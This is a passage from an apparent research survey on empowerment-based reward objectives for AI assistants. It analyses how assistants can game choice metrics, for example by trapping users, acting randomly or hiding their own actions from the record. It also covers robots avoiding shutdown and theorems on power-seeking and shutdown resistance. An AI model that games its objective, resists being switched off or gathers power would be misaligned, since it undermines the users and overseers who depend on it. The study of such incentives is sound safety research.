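This measure is at most the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it only if every reachable state is equally likely. A program can estimate the measure from samples without listing every state.

Immediate choice is simpler still. It looks one step ahead and assumes that no two actions lead to the same state. The variety of next states is then just the variety of the user's next actions, so the measure becomes the entropy of the user's policy π:

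immediate choice = H(π(action | s))

Computing this takes only the user's action probabilities, but the assumption behind it fails near walls. If a user in a grid picks at random among five actions (four moves and standing still), the policy has an entropy of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits everywhere. But in a dead end, three of the moves run into walls, so four of the five actions leave the user in the same cell, and the next state has an entropy of only 0.72 bits.

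Immediate choice also depends on how undecided the user is. Suppose a user has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one about 95 percent of the time. Immediate choice is then 0.28 bits. If the assistant destroys whatever made the better action valuable, both actions are worth 0 and the user picks between them at random. Immediate choice rises to 1 bit, even though the user has lost the only option worth choosing.

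### When choice equals empowerment

Entropic choice keeps only the first term of the empowerment formula, H(S′) − H(S′ | A), and calculates it for the policy the user actually follows. If the user's actions fully determine the outcome, the second term is zero, so entropic choice equals effective empowerment over the same n steps. It equals full empowerment if the user is also equally likely to reach every available state.

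The table applies the measures to a user who makes one decision at the junction from the earlier examples. All values except discrete choice are in bits.

| Situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exits, user picks each equally often | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four exits, user takes one 97% of the time and the others 1% each | 4 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.24 |
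| Two exits, slippery floor, user picks each equally often | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Wind carries the user through one of four exits at random | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the logarithm of discrete choice matches empowerment, because the user tries each exit some of the time and always gets through the one they pick. In the last two rows, both kinds of choice overstate the user's control.

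An assistant rewarded for entropic choice could therefore raise its score by making the world less predictable. The user in the second row would go from 0.24 bits to 2 bits if the assistant switched on a fan strong enough to produce the wind in the fourth row. The variance proxy in *AvE* has this weakness, but it matters less in environments like the grids, where a move almost always has its intended effect.

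Franzmeyer and colleagues defend choice by arguing that an agent with more reachable states can do better on many possible goals, and they cite theorems on power-seeking as support. Like the guarantees for empowerment, this claim is about many goals taken together, not any particular one.

### One state for two agents

When an assistant is added, the state S′ includes the assistant's position as well as the user's. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the same kind of joint state. An assistant that maximizes the entropy of this state gets reward for variety in both the user's positions and its own.

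Suppose the user is equally likely to end up in either of two positions and the assistant in any of four, independently of each other. There are 2 × 4 = 8 equally likely combinations, so the joint state has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, only 1 of which comes from the user. If the assistant moves to a larger room where it is equally likely to end up in any of eight positions, there are 16 combinations and the entropy is 4 bits. The assistant's reward has risen by 1 bit, although the user's options haven't changed.

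Freeing the user to reach four positions instead of two would have earned the assistant the same extra bit. When it is easier for the assistant to move to a larger room, it has reason to do that instead. It can even increase its reward by trapping the user, as in the third row below.

| Situation | User's positions | Assistant's positions | Entropy of joint state | User's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
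| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Assistant moves to a larger room | 2 | 8 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Assistant traps the user and roams widely | 1 | 16 | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Assistant stands on a switch that opens the user's door | 8 | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The last row shows the most helpful action available to the assistant, but it scores no higher than the starting point and lower than wandering around a larger room. To hold a door open, the assistant must stay put, which the joint score penalizes.

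The assistant gains these extra bits only if its movements are unpredictable. An assistant that always walks to the same cell adds no entropy, however much space surrounds it. Entropic choice, applied to the joint state, therefore rewards the assistant both for having room to move and for moving at random within it. Discrete choice also rewards room to move, but the positions don't have to be equally likely, because every position the assistant has some chance of reaching adds to the count.

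### Conditioning on the assistant's actions

Franzmeyer and colleagues' correction is to measure how uncertain the later state remains once the assistant's actions are known:

corrected choice = H(S′ | A_assistant, s)

Here A_assistant is the sequence of actions the assistant takes over the same n steps. If those actions determine the assistant's position, its position adds nothing to the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the score is 1 bit whether the assistant has four positions or eight. Standing on the switch now scores 3 bits, and trapping the user scores 0.

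The chain rule of entropy, which splits the uncertainty about two things into separate parts, gives another way to write this:

H(S′ | A_assistant, s) = H(S′, A_assistant | s) − H(A_assistant | s)

The first term on the right is the joint uncertainty about the later state and the assistant's actions. The second is the uncertainty about the assistant's actions alone. If the assistant has four positions and one action leads to each, the terms are 3 and 2 bits. With eight positions, they are 4 and 3 bits. Any bit that the assistant adds by acting less predictably appears in both terms and cancels.

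A simpler remedy would be to measure only the user's position, but this would still count movement caused by the assistant as the user's choice. Suppose an assistant picks up the user and sets them down in one of four rooms at random. The user's position has 2 bits of entropy, although the user decided nothing. Corrected choice is 0, because the assistant's actions determine the room.

The correction still rewards the assistant for opening a door, because what the user can do depends on what the assistant did. If an open door gives the user four positions instead of one, and the assistant opens it half the time, corrected choice is 1 bit, the average of 2 bits with the door open and 0 bits with it closed. If the assistant always opens the door, corrected choice is 2 bits.

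The cancellation is complete only when the assistant's actions fully determine what happens to the assistant. On a slippery floor, it might reach the intended cell nine times in ten and slide into one particular other cell the rest of the time. Knowing its actions then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its position, so the corrected score is 1.47 bits, even though the user contributes only 1. An assistant could raise its score by standing somewhere slippery, although it would have less control over its movements there.

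The correction also doesn't remove anyone else's variety. Franzmeyer and colleagues state it for two agents. If the joint state also included a bystander who was equally likely to end up in any of four places, and the assistant's actions didn't help predict which one, the score would include 2 bits for the bystander. That would give the assistant some reason to leave bystanders free to move, but it would also let a gain for a bystander make up for a loss to the user, which is strange for a measure of the user's options.

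Measures based on the influence of the user's actions largely avoid the problem. In the original example, learning the user's action reduces the uncertainty about the joint state from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. When the assistant has eight positions, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 3, and the mutual information is again 1 bit. ESR, the method of Myers and colleagues, measures influence this way.

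Immediate choice also needs no correction. It depends only on how the user chooses among actions, not on the assistant's future positions, so conditioning on the assistant's actions leaves it unchanged.

### Doors and dead ends

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested their approach on small grids containing a user, an assistant and an apple the user wanted. Each agent could move in four directions or stay still. The user learned to go for the apple while the assistant moved at random. The researchers then froze the user's policy and trained the assistant to maximize the discounted sum of the user's choice, with no reward for the apple.

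In the door scenario, a closed door separated the user from the apple, and the door opened only while the assistant stood on a switch that the user couldn't operate. In the dead-end scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. The user could get the apple without help, but the assistant could block the way by standing in the entrance.

The researchers varied the measure's horizon (1, 3 or 12 steps) and how much the assistant valued later choice (a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7). With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the assistant succeeded in both scenarios. In the first, it went to the switch and stayed there, and in the second, it kept to a distant cell. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour.

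With short horizons and the low discount factor, the assistant did nothing useful about the door. Over a one-step horizon, a user who isn't next to the door has the same options whether it is open or closed. The assistant must also walk to the switch before the door opens, which delays any gain. A gain three steps away keeps 34 percent of its value with a discount factor of 0.7, but only 0.1 percent with a factor of 0.1.

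In the dead-end scenario, an assistant with a short horizon and the high discount factor harmed the user by blocking the entrance, which kept the user from the apple. For a user moving at random, one-step choice is 2.32 bits in an open cell and 0.72 bits in the dead end. An assistant that gives weight to the user's future choice but measures it one step at a time therefore gets more reward if the user never goes in. A 12-step measure scores the dead end higher because the user has time to walk out again. It also counts the passage's cells among the places the user could reach, so blocking the entrance lowers the score.

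The assistant here obstructed the user because the measure of the user's options covered too short a time horizon. The assistant was not seeking freedom for itself, so removing its variety from the score can't fix the problem.

The empowerment method from *AvE* did worse in these two scenarios. An assistant using it opened the door with a planning horizon of 3 steps, but not with 1 or 12. In the other scenario, it left the passage clear with a horizon of 1 and blocked it with horizons of 3 and 12. No horizon that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried worked in both. Their own method succeeded in both with the same settings, but two small layouts with a yes-or-no outcome can't establish how often either method would fail elsewhere.

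These grids are also a weak test of the correction itself. To estimate the user's choice, the researchers assumed that the assistant would stay still for the next n steps. A stationary assistant has only one future position, so this assumption removed the assistant's own variety from the estimate. This is a special case of conditioning on the assistant's actions, using one fixed sequence instead of an average over everything it might do. The assumption works for the door, which stays open as long as the assistant remains on the switch, but it would work less well for a task that requires continuous movement, such as clearing a path ahead of someone as they walk.

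### Foraging with a partner

Estimating where the user might be many steps later takes a lot of computation, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in their larger environments. They also left out the *AvE* method there, partly because of the computation it requires.

The next test was level-based foraging, a grid game in which two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers trained two agents that shared the reward for each apple. They then froze one to serve as the user and paired it with a new assistant, which received no reward for apples. At each step, the assistant's reward was the entropy of the user's policy.

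Before training the assistant, they checked whether this entropy tracked the user's success. Averaged over 100 episodes, it was substantially higher when the user had a cooperative partner than when the partner acted at random. This is likely because a user waiting beside an apple for the partner has only one sensible action, to keep waiting. When the partner arrives, they collect the apple and the user can set off in several directions.

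With the trained assistant, the user collected about as many apples as with a partner trained directly on the apple reward, and far more than with an assistant that acted at random or one that learned to explore as widely as possible. The exploring assistant is a useful comparison because it pursued variety without regard to whose it was.

The test conditions favoured the method in two ways. The user had learned to forage alongside a cooperative partner, so it already behaved in ways a helpful assistant could fit in with. The researchers also calculated the reward directly from the user's policy. They describe how an assistant could estimate the necessary probabilities from observation, but using estimates in this test would have mixed estimation errors with the effects of the objective. An assistant for people would have to use estimates, because it can't access a real person's action probabilities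 directly.

### Protecting a user from pursuers

The last of the larger environments was a game of tag in a continuous space. Opponents earned reward for catching the user, who lost reward when caught. The researchers trained the opponents and the user, froze their policies, and then added three assistants. Each assistant's reward was the user's immediate choice, minus a small penalty for leaving the playing area.

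Here too, immediate choice is a plausible stand-in for safety, because a user has few good directions to run in when a pursuer is close behind and many when nobody is nearby. The measure could be misleading, since a cornered user would also score highly if every direction were equally bad. In this game, though, maximizing it did protect the user.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that opponents caught the user less often per episode with the trained assistants present than with no assistants, with assistants that moved at random, or with assistants that had learned only to stay inside the boundary. The trained assistants also did better than assistants that received the user's own reward. The researchers suggest that this is because the user's reward changes only rarely, mainly when an opponent makes a catch, whereas the user's choice changes constantly and gives the assistants more to learn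 from.

The comparison therefore shows that choice can be easier to learn from than the user's actual goal, not that it is a better goal. Given enough training, assistants that maximize the user's reward should protect the user at least as well by that standard.

The assistants protected the user by restricting the opponents. They learned to intercept the opponents before they reached the user. The opponents couldn't learn to go around the assistants because they couldn't see them and the opponents' policies were frozen. The number of catches shows how this affected the user, but nobody measured how many options the opponents lost.

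In a game of tag, that loss is the goal, because the opponents' only aim is to catch the user. The game fits Yang and colleagues' description of earlier work in which the user and bystanders are adversaries. But the assistants' reward didn't include the opponents' intentions. It depended on how the user chose among actions. A harmless passer-by who made the user hesitate less could lower the reward as a pursuer does, which would give the assistants a reason to keep the passer-by away.

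Foraging and tag used immediate choice, which doesn't need the correction to entropic choice, so neither tested it. In the grids, the assistant was assumed to hold still, so the case for the correction rests mainly on the algebra. The algebra is sound, but it covers only what the assistant is directly rewarded for.

### Reach as a means of helping

Suppose an assistant maximizes corrected choice for a user who can reach two places, worth 1 bit per step. A key two steps away would let the assistant open a door, letting the user reach four places, worth 2 bits per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, doing nothing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits in total, and fetching the key is worth 1 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 18.1 bits. The assistant therefore fetches the key, even though it gets no reward for its own freedom of movement.

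If the key also opens other rooms, or lets the assistant lock the user in, those abilities don't change the score. After opening the door, the assistant scores 18.1 bits whether it hands over the key or keeps it, as long as the user can reach the same four places either way. Keeping the key may score higher when the assistant expects to need it again for another of the user's doors.

The variety of the assistant's positions is in any case a poor measure of its reach. In the door scenario, the helpful assistant stayed on one cell, so the variety of its positions fell to almost nothing. Yet it controlled whether the user could pass, because it could have shut the door at any moment by stepping off the switch. The correction lets an assistant give up its freedom of movement to help someone, but it doesn't measure the control the assistant gains over that person by helping.

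The corrected score also depends on an accurate record of what the assistant did. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant can gain reward by limiting what it observes. Under ESR, for example, suppose a user always stays in one of two rooms, each equally likely, and presses a red button in one and a blue button in the other. The buttons do nothing. If the assistant sees which room the user is in, it learns nothing more from the button, so the user's measured influence is 0 bits. If it covers its camera during the press and uncovers it afterwards, the button's colour predicts the room perfectly, and measured influence rises to 1 bit. Corrected choice has a similar weakness. If the assistant in the original example could keep its own actions out of the record, nothing would cancel the variety of its positions, and its score would rise from 1 bit back to 3.

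## What changes when the assistant's own options are part of the objective?

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried to keep an assistant's freedom of movement out of its reward. Other researchers have included the assistant's empowerment in the objective, because an assistant that can no longer act can't help anyone. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, did so for computer-controlled companions in games (non-player characters, or NPCs). Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed a similar objective for robots that work near people.

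Assistants protect themselves when their own options are part of the objective. But the extra reward also gave them an incentive to stay away from the people they were supposed to help, and the designers had to add further terms and assumptions to bring them back.

### Three kinds of influence

In the game, an assistant accompanies the player, who is the user, through rooms and corridors with enemies in them. The assistant doesn't learn from experience. Before each move, it simulates the next few steps, gives every available action a score and takes the best one:

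score = α_U · E_user + α_A · E_assistant + α_T · E_transfer

All three quantities are expected values of empowerment in the original sense, the most information that actions could carry about later perceptions. E_user relates the user's actions to what the user later perceives, and E_assistant does the same for the assistant. The third term, transfer empowerment, connects the two agents. It relates the assistant's actions to what the user later perceives:

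E_transfer = max over p(a) of I(A_assistant; S_user)

Suppose the assistant can push a user one cell left, push them one cell right or leave them alone. If the user can tell where they are, transfer empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. This value is the same whether the push takes the user out of danger or into it. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton added transfer empowerment to keep the assistant where it could affect the user. They call this operational proximity, and it may mean standing next to the user or beside a distant switch that opens the user's door.

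They weighted the user's empowerment at 0.5, the assistant's own at 0.2 and transfer at 0.3, values they found by trial and error. They had the assistant look two moves ahead.

### What the companion did

In the first scenario, an enemy was about to shoot the user. The assistant killed the enemy whenever the weight on the user's empowerment was above zero, whatever the other two weights were. It did this even when the enemy posed no threat to the assistant, so protecting the user didn't depend on the term for the assistant's own empowerment.

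At first, the assistant protected only players who were close to death. In many games, a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy one can, so a two-move simulation shows no loss of empowerment when the player gets hurt. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge recalled that the assistant ignored the loss of the first eight or nine of the player's ten health points and occasionally shot the player. The researchers solved this by making actions fail more often as health falls. A character with 2 of its 10 points left now succeeds one time in five, so every injury lowers its empowerment.

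The term for the assistant's own empowerment could keep it from following the user into a corridor. A corridor allows few moves, so an assistant that maximizes only its own empowerment stays in the middle of the room. With the other weights at their usual values, the assistant followed the user through only if the weight on transfer was at least 0.3.

The assistant also kept away from the user. Its simulation treated all the user's possible moves as equally likely, including shooting the assistant, so standing in the user's line of fire lowered the assistant's expected empowerment. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton therefore added a "trust" rule, which excludes from the simulation any move by the user that would probably reduce the assistant's empowerment to zero. The assistant then stayed close, usually on a diagonal where it didn't block the user's way.

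In the last scenario, enemies threatened the assistant and the user at the same time. When the user had health to spare, the assistant first escaped its own attacker and let the user take a hit. It then killed the user's attacker, followed by its own. When the user had only one health point left, the assistant sacrificed itself to save the user.

Whether the assistant saves the user or itself depends on how capable each of them is, as well as on the weights. Suppose only one can survive, which leaves no transfer empowerment to count. If both have 4 bits of empowerment, saving the user scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and saving the assistant scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the assistant gives itself up. But if the assistant had more than 10 bits and the user still had 4, the assistant would save itself with the same weights, because doing so would score more than 2.

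The evidence for this is qualitative. The researchers built a few scenarios and described what happened in them, without measuring how often users succeeded. Guckelsberger's later doctoral work, summarized by the QMUL Game AI Research Group (2020), also relied on two similar observational studies.

### Replacing the three laws of robotics

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to injure people or let people come to harm, require it to obey people unless that would cause harm, and require it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Salge and Polani argue that a machine can't reliably apply rules like these, because words such as "harm" are ambiguous even to lawyers. They replace each law with a quantity a robot could calculate. They present these quantities as rules of thumb for behaviour, not as a complete robot ethics.

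The table shows which quantity stands in for which law and how the proposal differs from the game companion.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose perceptions | Weight in the 2016 companion | Law in the 2017 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's empowerment | User | User | 0.5 | First: protect people |
| User-to-assistant transfer | User | Assistant | Not used | Second: obey |
| Assistant's own empowerment | Assistant | Assistant | 0.2 | Third: protect itself |
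| Assistant-to-user transfer | Assistant | User | 0.3 | Not used |

To illustrate the first law, Salge and Polani simulated a laser that blocks a person's way but is harmless to the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. Blocking the beam has this effect only when the person is near the laser, so the robot has no reason to do it earlier. If the robot stands right beside the person, it gets in the way and lowers the person's empowerment.

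For the third law, they simulated a robot with a safety mechanism that switches it off whenever a person comes too close. The robot's empowerment falls to zero inside that distance and is already low just outside it, because the person might step forward. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from anyone who could switch it off. If it can better predict where the person is heading, it can come closer on the side where the person is unlikely to go. The trust rule from the game would remove much of the remaining incentive to keep away, but only by leaving the switch-off out of the robot's predictions, which would be wrong if the person did intend to switch it off.

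### Who steers whom

The second law depends on the direction of transfer empowerment. In the game, the assistant scored higher when it could influence the user. Salge and Polani reverse this, so the robot scores higher when the user can influence it. Both versions keep the two close together, but only Salge and Polani's lets the user steer the robot.

The user can influence the robot by changing its surroundings, for instance by blocking its path, or by doing something the robot responds to. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot moves in the same direction as the user whenever it can see them. If the user can walk in any of four directions and the robot always copies them, user-to-assistant transfer is 2 bits. It is zero if the robot ignores the user and the user can't affect it in any other way.

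This measure requires only that the robot respond consistently. A robot that always moves in the opposite direction also scores 2 bits. Salge and Polani expect people to learn how the robot responds and to use their own movements as simple commands. The measure is a weak substitute for obedience, because it rewards any reliable response, whether or not the person wanted it.

The paper gives two reasons for preferring user-to-assistant transfer to assistant-to-user transfer. First, the robot can make itself easier to steer by adjusting its own responses, whereas raising assistant-to-user transfer in the same way would require the person to respond more reliably to the robot. Second, control over a shared part of the world is limited. In the shutdown simulation, user-to-assistant transfer is highest in a ring around the person, at the distance where one step decides whether the robot stops.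 The robot's own empowerment starts to fall in that ring, because the robot loses the control over its position that the person gains. A reward for assistant-to-user transfer could therefore lead the robot to take control away from the person.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this trade-off. It defines an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions, and shows that this plasticity always equals the empowerment of whatever the agent is interacting with. When two agents respond only to each other's actions, the plasticity of one is the empowerment of the other. The paper also proves an upper limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period. If each side has two possible signals, the limit is about 1 bit per exchange. An assistant therefore can't be as steerable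 as possible and as influential as possible at the same time. It can alternate between the two, and both can rise together while their sum is below the limit.

Transfer empowerment has also been used as a training reward. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) added it to the task reward shared by a team of simulated agents. Agents trained as a team often learn to rely on their partner's habits and fail when the partner does something else. The added term measures how much one agent's action could influence the other's next action, so the influence has to pass through the second agent's decision. In the experiments, a speaker knew which landmark was the target and sent symbols to a listener who had to go there. One version had six landmarks and only five symbols, so the speaker could not name the target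 and did better to direct the listener step by step. The added reward improved performance in the three tasks. The agents still needed the task reward to learn useful responses because, as van der Heiden and colleagues note, transfer empowerment alone doesn't measure whether a reaction is any good.

### When the terms conflict

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton suggest a strict order of priority, like that of Asimov's laws, as an alternative to their weights. The assistant would choose whatever is best for the user's empowerment. It would consider transfer only to break ties, and its own empowerment only to break any ties that remained.

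Salge and Polani doubt that this would work, because exact ties are rare. If one action gives the user even 0.001 bits more than another, the assistant has to take it, even if doing so destroys the assistant. They describe a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Under a strict reading of the three laws, it must let the robots be destroyed. They also defend the companion that let its user take a hit while it saved itself, since the user may well prefer losing some health to losing the companion.

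A weighted sum avoids such extreme results, but it requires deciding how much a bit of the assistant's empowerment is worth relative to a bit of the user's. Salge and Polani suggest that a longer time horizon might settle this. People would later be able to do less without robots, so a calculation over a long enough horizon would count the loss of the robots as a loss of human empowerment. They conjecture that maximizing human empowerment alone would then produce both self-preservation and responsiveness, in which case the other two terms would only be substitutes for a longer horizon.

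The terms also overlap. If the user can perceive everything the robot perceives, any influence the user has over the robot already counts towards the user's own empowerment. Salge and Polani separate the two terms by giving the user and the robot different sensors, partly so that a bit of the user's empowerment can count for more than a bit of transfer. The weight given to obedience therefore depends partly on what the designer assumes each can perceive.

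### The same method with the sign reversed

Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had already written the objective in a general form in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). The agent always maximizes its own empowerment and either maximizes or minimizes that of each other agent. They suggested that some restrictions can help people, as when a painting teacher temporarily limits a student to certain techniques. But an artificial partner might not know when to lift the restriction.

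In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius created hostile game characters by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. The weights were 0.5 for the character's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for character-to-player transfer, and the character looked three steps ahead. Because the transfer weight stayed positive, a character had reason to stay within reach of the player whether it was meant to help or to harm.

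With these weights and a long-range weapon, the character stayed in its own half of an arena and shot the player only if the player came in. When the researchers put almost all the weight on reducing the player's empowerment, the character left its half to chase the player. In an arena surrounded by lava, a character that could only move stood in the player's way. Once it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every route back.

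The researchers then gave the character the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them just before death, leaving them too little health to get back to solid ground. The character's objective rewarded low player empowerment, and a trapped player had little. Keeping the player alive also raised the character's own empowerment, because it could still control the player. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die.

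The behaviour of these characters shows that a program able to simulate how to free someone can use the same simulation to confine them, without any instructions about lava or healing. It also shows that a reward for an agent's own empowerment can give it a reason to keep another agent alive and under control. But these characters were explicitly rewarded for limiting the player, so their behaviour doesn't show that a helpful assistant would do the same.

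In the helpful companion, only the user's empowerment term counteracts that incentive. Suppose an action takes 1 bit of empowerment from the user and gives the assistant 1 bit of empowerment and 1 bit of influence over the user. With the 2016 weights, the score changes by −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0, so the assistant is indifferent. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton report no such behaviour in their companion. Replacing assistant-to-user transfer with user-to-assistant transfer in the objective would remove the 0.3, which is more than half of the reward for such an action.

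### Does an assistant need a reward for its own reach?

The case for the extra term is strongest when the assistant can't look far ahead. Suppose a falling beam will destroy a robot in two steps and the user will need the robot in twenty. If the robot looks only three steps ahead, its destruction doesn't change the user's calculated empowerment, but the robot's own empowerment drops to zero. The extra term therefore makes the robot step aside. Such short horizons are common because the computation required grows quickly as the robot looks further ahead. Salge told Quanta Magazine that this computational demand was the main reason the researchers hadn't put the combined objective on a real robot.

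But this argument supports keeping the robot working, whereas the term rewards any increase in what it can do. An increase from 4 bits to 8 earns as much as one from 0 to 4, even if the user needs nothing beyond the first 4. A designer could stop counting the robot's empowerment above some level. That would remove the reward for further growth, but the robot's score would still fall whenever someone switched it off.

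Even without the term for its own options, the assistant would have a reason to preserve itself. A robot that can't act has no influence over the user, and one that can't respond is much harder for the user to steer, so rewarding influence in either direction still favours staying in operation. If Salge and Polani's conjecture is right, a long-sighted robot would protect itself even if its objective counted only the user's empowerment.

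In the experiments, the extra term has more visible drawbacks than benefits. It made the companion stay out of the corridor and avoid the user. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot, from an earlier project they took part in, that combined a fixed instruction to follow a person with its own empowerment. The robot avoided a narrow passage between them because it would have had less room to move there. The clearest possible benefit is in the scenario where the companion saved itself first and the user survived with an injury, but Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton don't report what would have happened there without the extra term.

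*AvE* (Du et al., 2020) leaves both the assistant's own empowerment and transfer empowerment out of the objective. The assistant still freed trapped users in the grid world, but nothing there could damage it or switch it off. Those trials therefore don't show whether an assistant in a more dangerous place would need a reward for protecting itself.

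## Would such an assistant gather power or refuse to be switched off?

Salge and Polani's simulated robot kept away from anyone who could switch it off, but it was rewarded for its own empowerment. For an assistant rewarded only for the user's options, most of the evidence is mathematical. General theorems about power-seeking describe what most objectives favour, so they may not hold for this one. Heitzig and Potham analysed a specific objective of this kind and found that the assistant would bind itself with promises and usually let the user pause it, but would usually stop the user from destroying it.

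### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how an agent would behave if it acted optimally but nobody knew its reward function. They define its power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can collect from state s when its reward function is R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

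Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 0.67. With nine states to pick from, its power is 0.9.

These figures depend on how likely each reward function is, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any probabilities. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Keeping more options open is optimal for at least as many of these shuffled versions as giving options up is.

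For example, suppose an agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and aims only to maximize its average reward over an endless future. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid shutdown. With 99 states besides shutdown, avoiding it is best in 99 percent of the assignments.

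The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. The result about shutdown also requires an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is suboptimal under most reward functions, so a typical agent doesn't seek power in every environment. They conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others.

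An assistant's objective is one particular reward function, such as one that rewards the number of exits open to the user. Shuffling those rewards among the states produces functions that might reward a blocked exit or a box in a certain corner. By the theorem, most of the shuffled functions favour staying switched on, but the original might not. For example, if the assistant drew so much current that the user's lift couldn't run, the original would favour switching off.

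Another reason the fit is loose is that the theorems assume the reward depends only on the current state, whereas a user's options also depend on what the assistant will do next. Someone facing a locked door has more options if the assistant will unlock it on request than if it won't, even though the door is locked either way.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that such theorems don't show that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. Even if power is useful for many goals, some agents may not pursue it, and others may not pursue enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its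 goals, and those goals might include benefiting humanity.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling, because an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on a shuffled version of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. To know how likely an agent is to have bad values, we have to look at how it acquired them.

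Another objection is that the number of states may be weak evidence of whether an agent would accept shutdown. A thought experiment replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so designers could remove the danger by building one. But if an agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, their number is weak evidence that it would go in.

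An assistant rewarded for the user's options would be no more drawn to a thousand states that differ only in which sheep it is counting than to one of them, because the user can do exactly as much in each. But it would still compare how much the user can do with its help and without it, and that comparison can favour staying on. Thorstad's critique therefore removes a general reason to expect such an assistant to resist shutdown, but gives no particular reason to expect it to accept shutdown.

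In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because the agent's options can't always be ranked by power. An assistant choosing between a winch and a key, for example, may find that each lets it do things the other doesn't.

Training could also give an assistant a goal its designers never rewarded. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves, so in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. An assistant that often fetches tools for its user might likewise collect tools for their own sake. Thorstad thinks broader training makes this less likely, and reports that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, called hoarding keys counterproductive when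 he asked. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after training on a different reward.

### Why obedience can make reach worth having

One can argue more directly that an assistant rewarded for the user's options will gather power. Suppose the user can bring about two outcomes alone and an obedient assistant can bring about two others on request. The user then has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits. If the assistant becomes able to bring about four more, the user has eight, or 3 bits, so the assistant has increased its reward by increasing its own reach.

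The assistant gets that bit only because it obeys the user. If it ignored the user, its new abilities would add nothing to what the user could choose. An obedient assistant gives its user more options the more reach it has, so the objective rewards obedience and reach together. Each new ability adds fewer bits than the one before, but the total keeps rising.

The argument fails if the user doesn't know about an ability or can't ask for it. It also fails if the assistant takes over something the user already controlled. If an assistant takes charge of the user's boat and sails it wherever the user asks, the user can reach the same places as before. The score stays the same, so it doesn't reflect the user's new dependence on the assistant to go anywhere.

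The hardest case is an order to switch off. Obeying it gives the user one thing they asked for but ends the assistant's ability to carry out later requests. If those requests would add more to the user's score than this one, the objective favours disobeying. But the argument for gathering reach assumed that the assistant would obey. When obeying and keeping reach conflict depends on how the assistant values present and future options, which Heitzig and Potham specify.

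### Measuring power by goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, introduced a measure based on the goals a person could attain, which they refined in 2026. A goal is a set of states that the user might want to bring about, such as all the states in which the user is in the kitchen. For every goal g on a list of possible goals, the assistant estimates the user's ability to attain it from state s:

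C(g, s) = 1 if g is already attained in s

C(g, s) = γ_user · average of C(g, s′) over the possible next states s′, otherwise

If the process ends without reaching the goal, C is 0. The average assumes that the user pursues g and the assistant follows its own policy. C is therefore the probability that the user succeeds, discounted for each step of delay.

The user's goal-based power adds these abilities up over all the goals:

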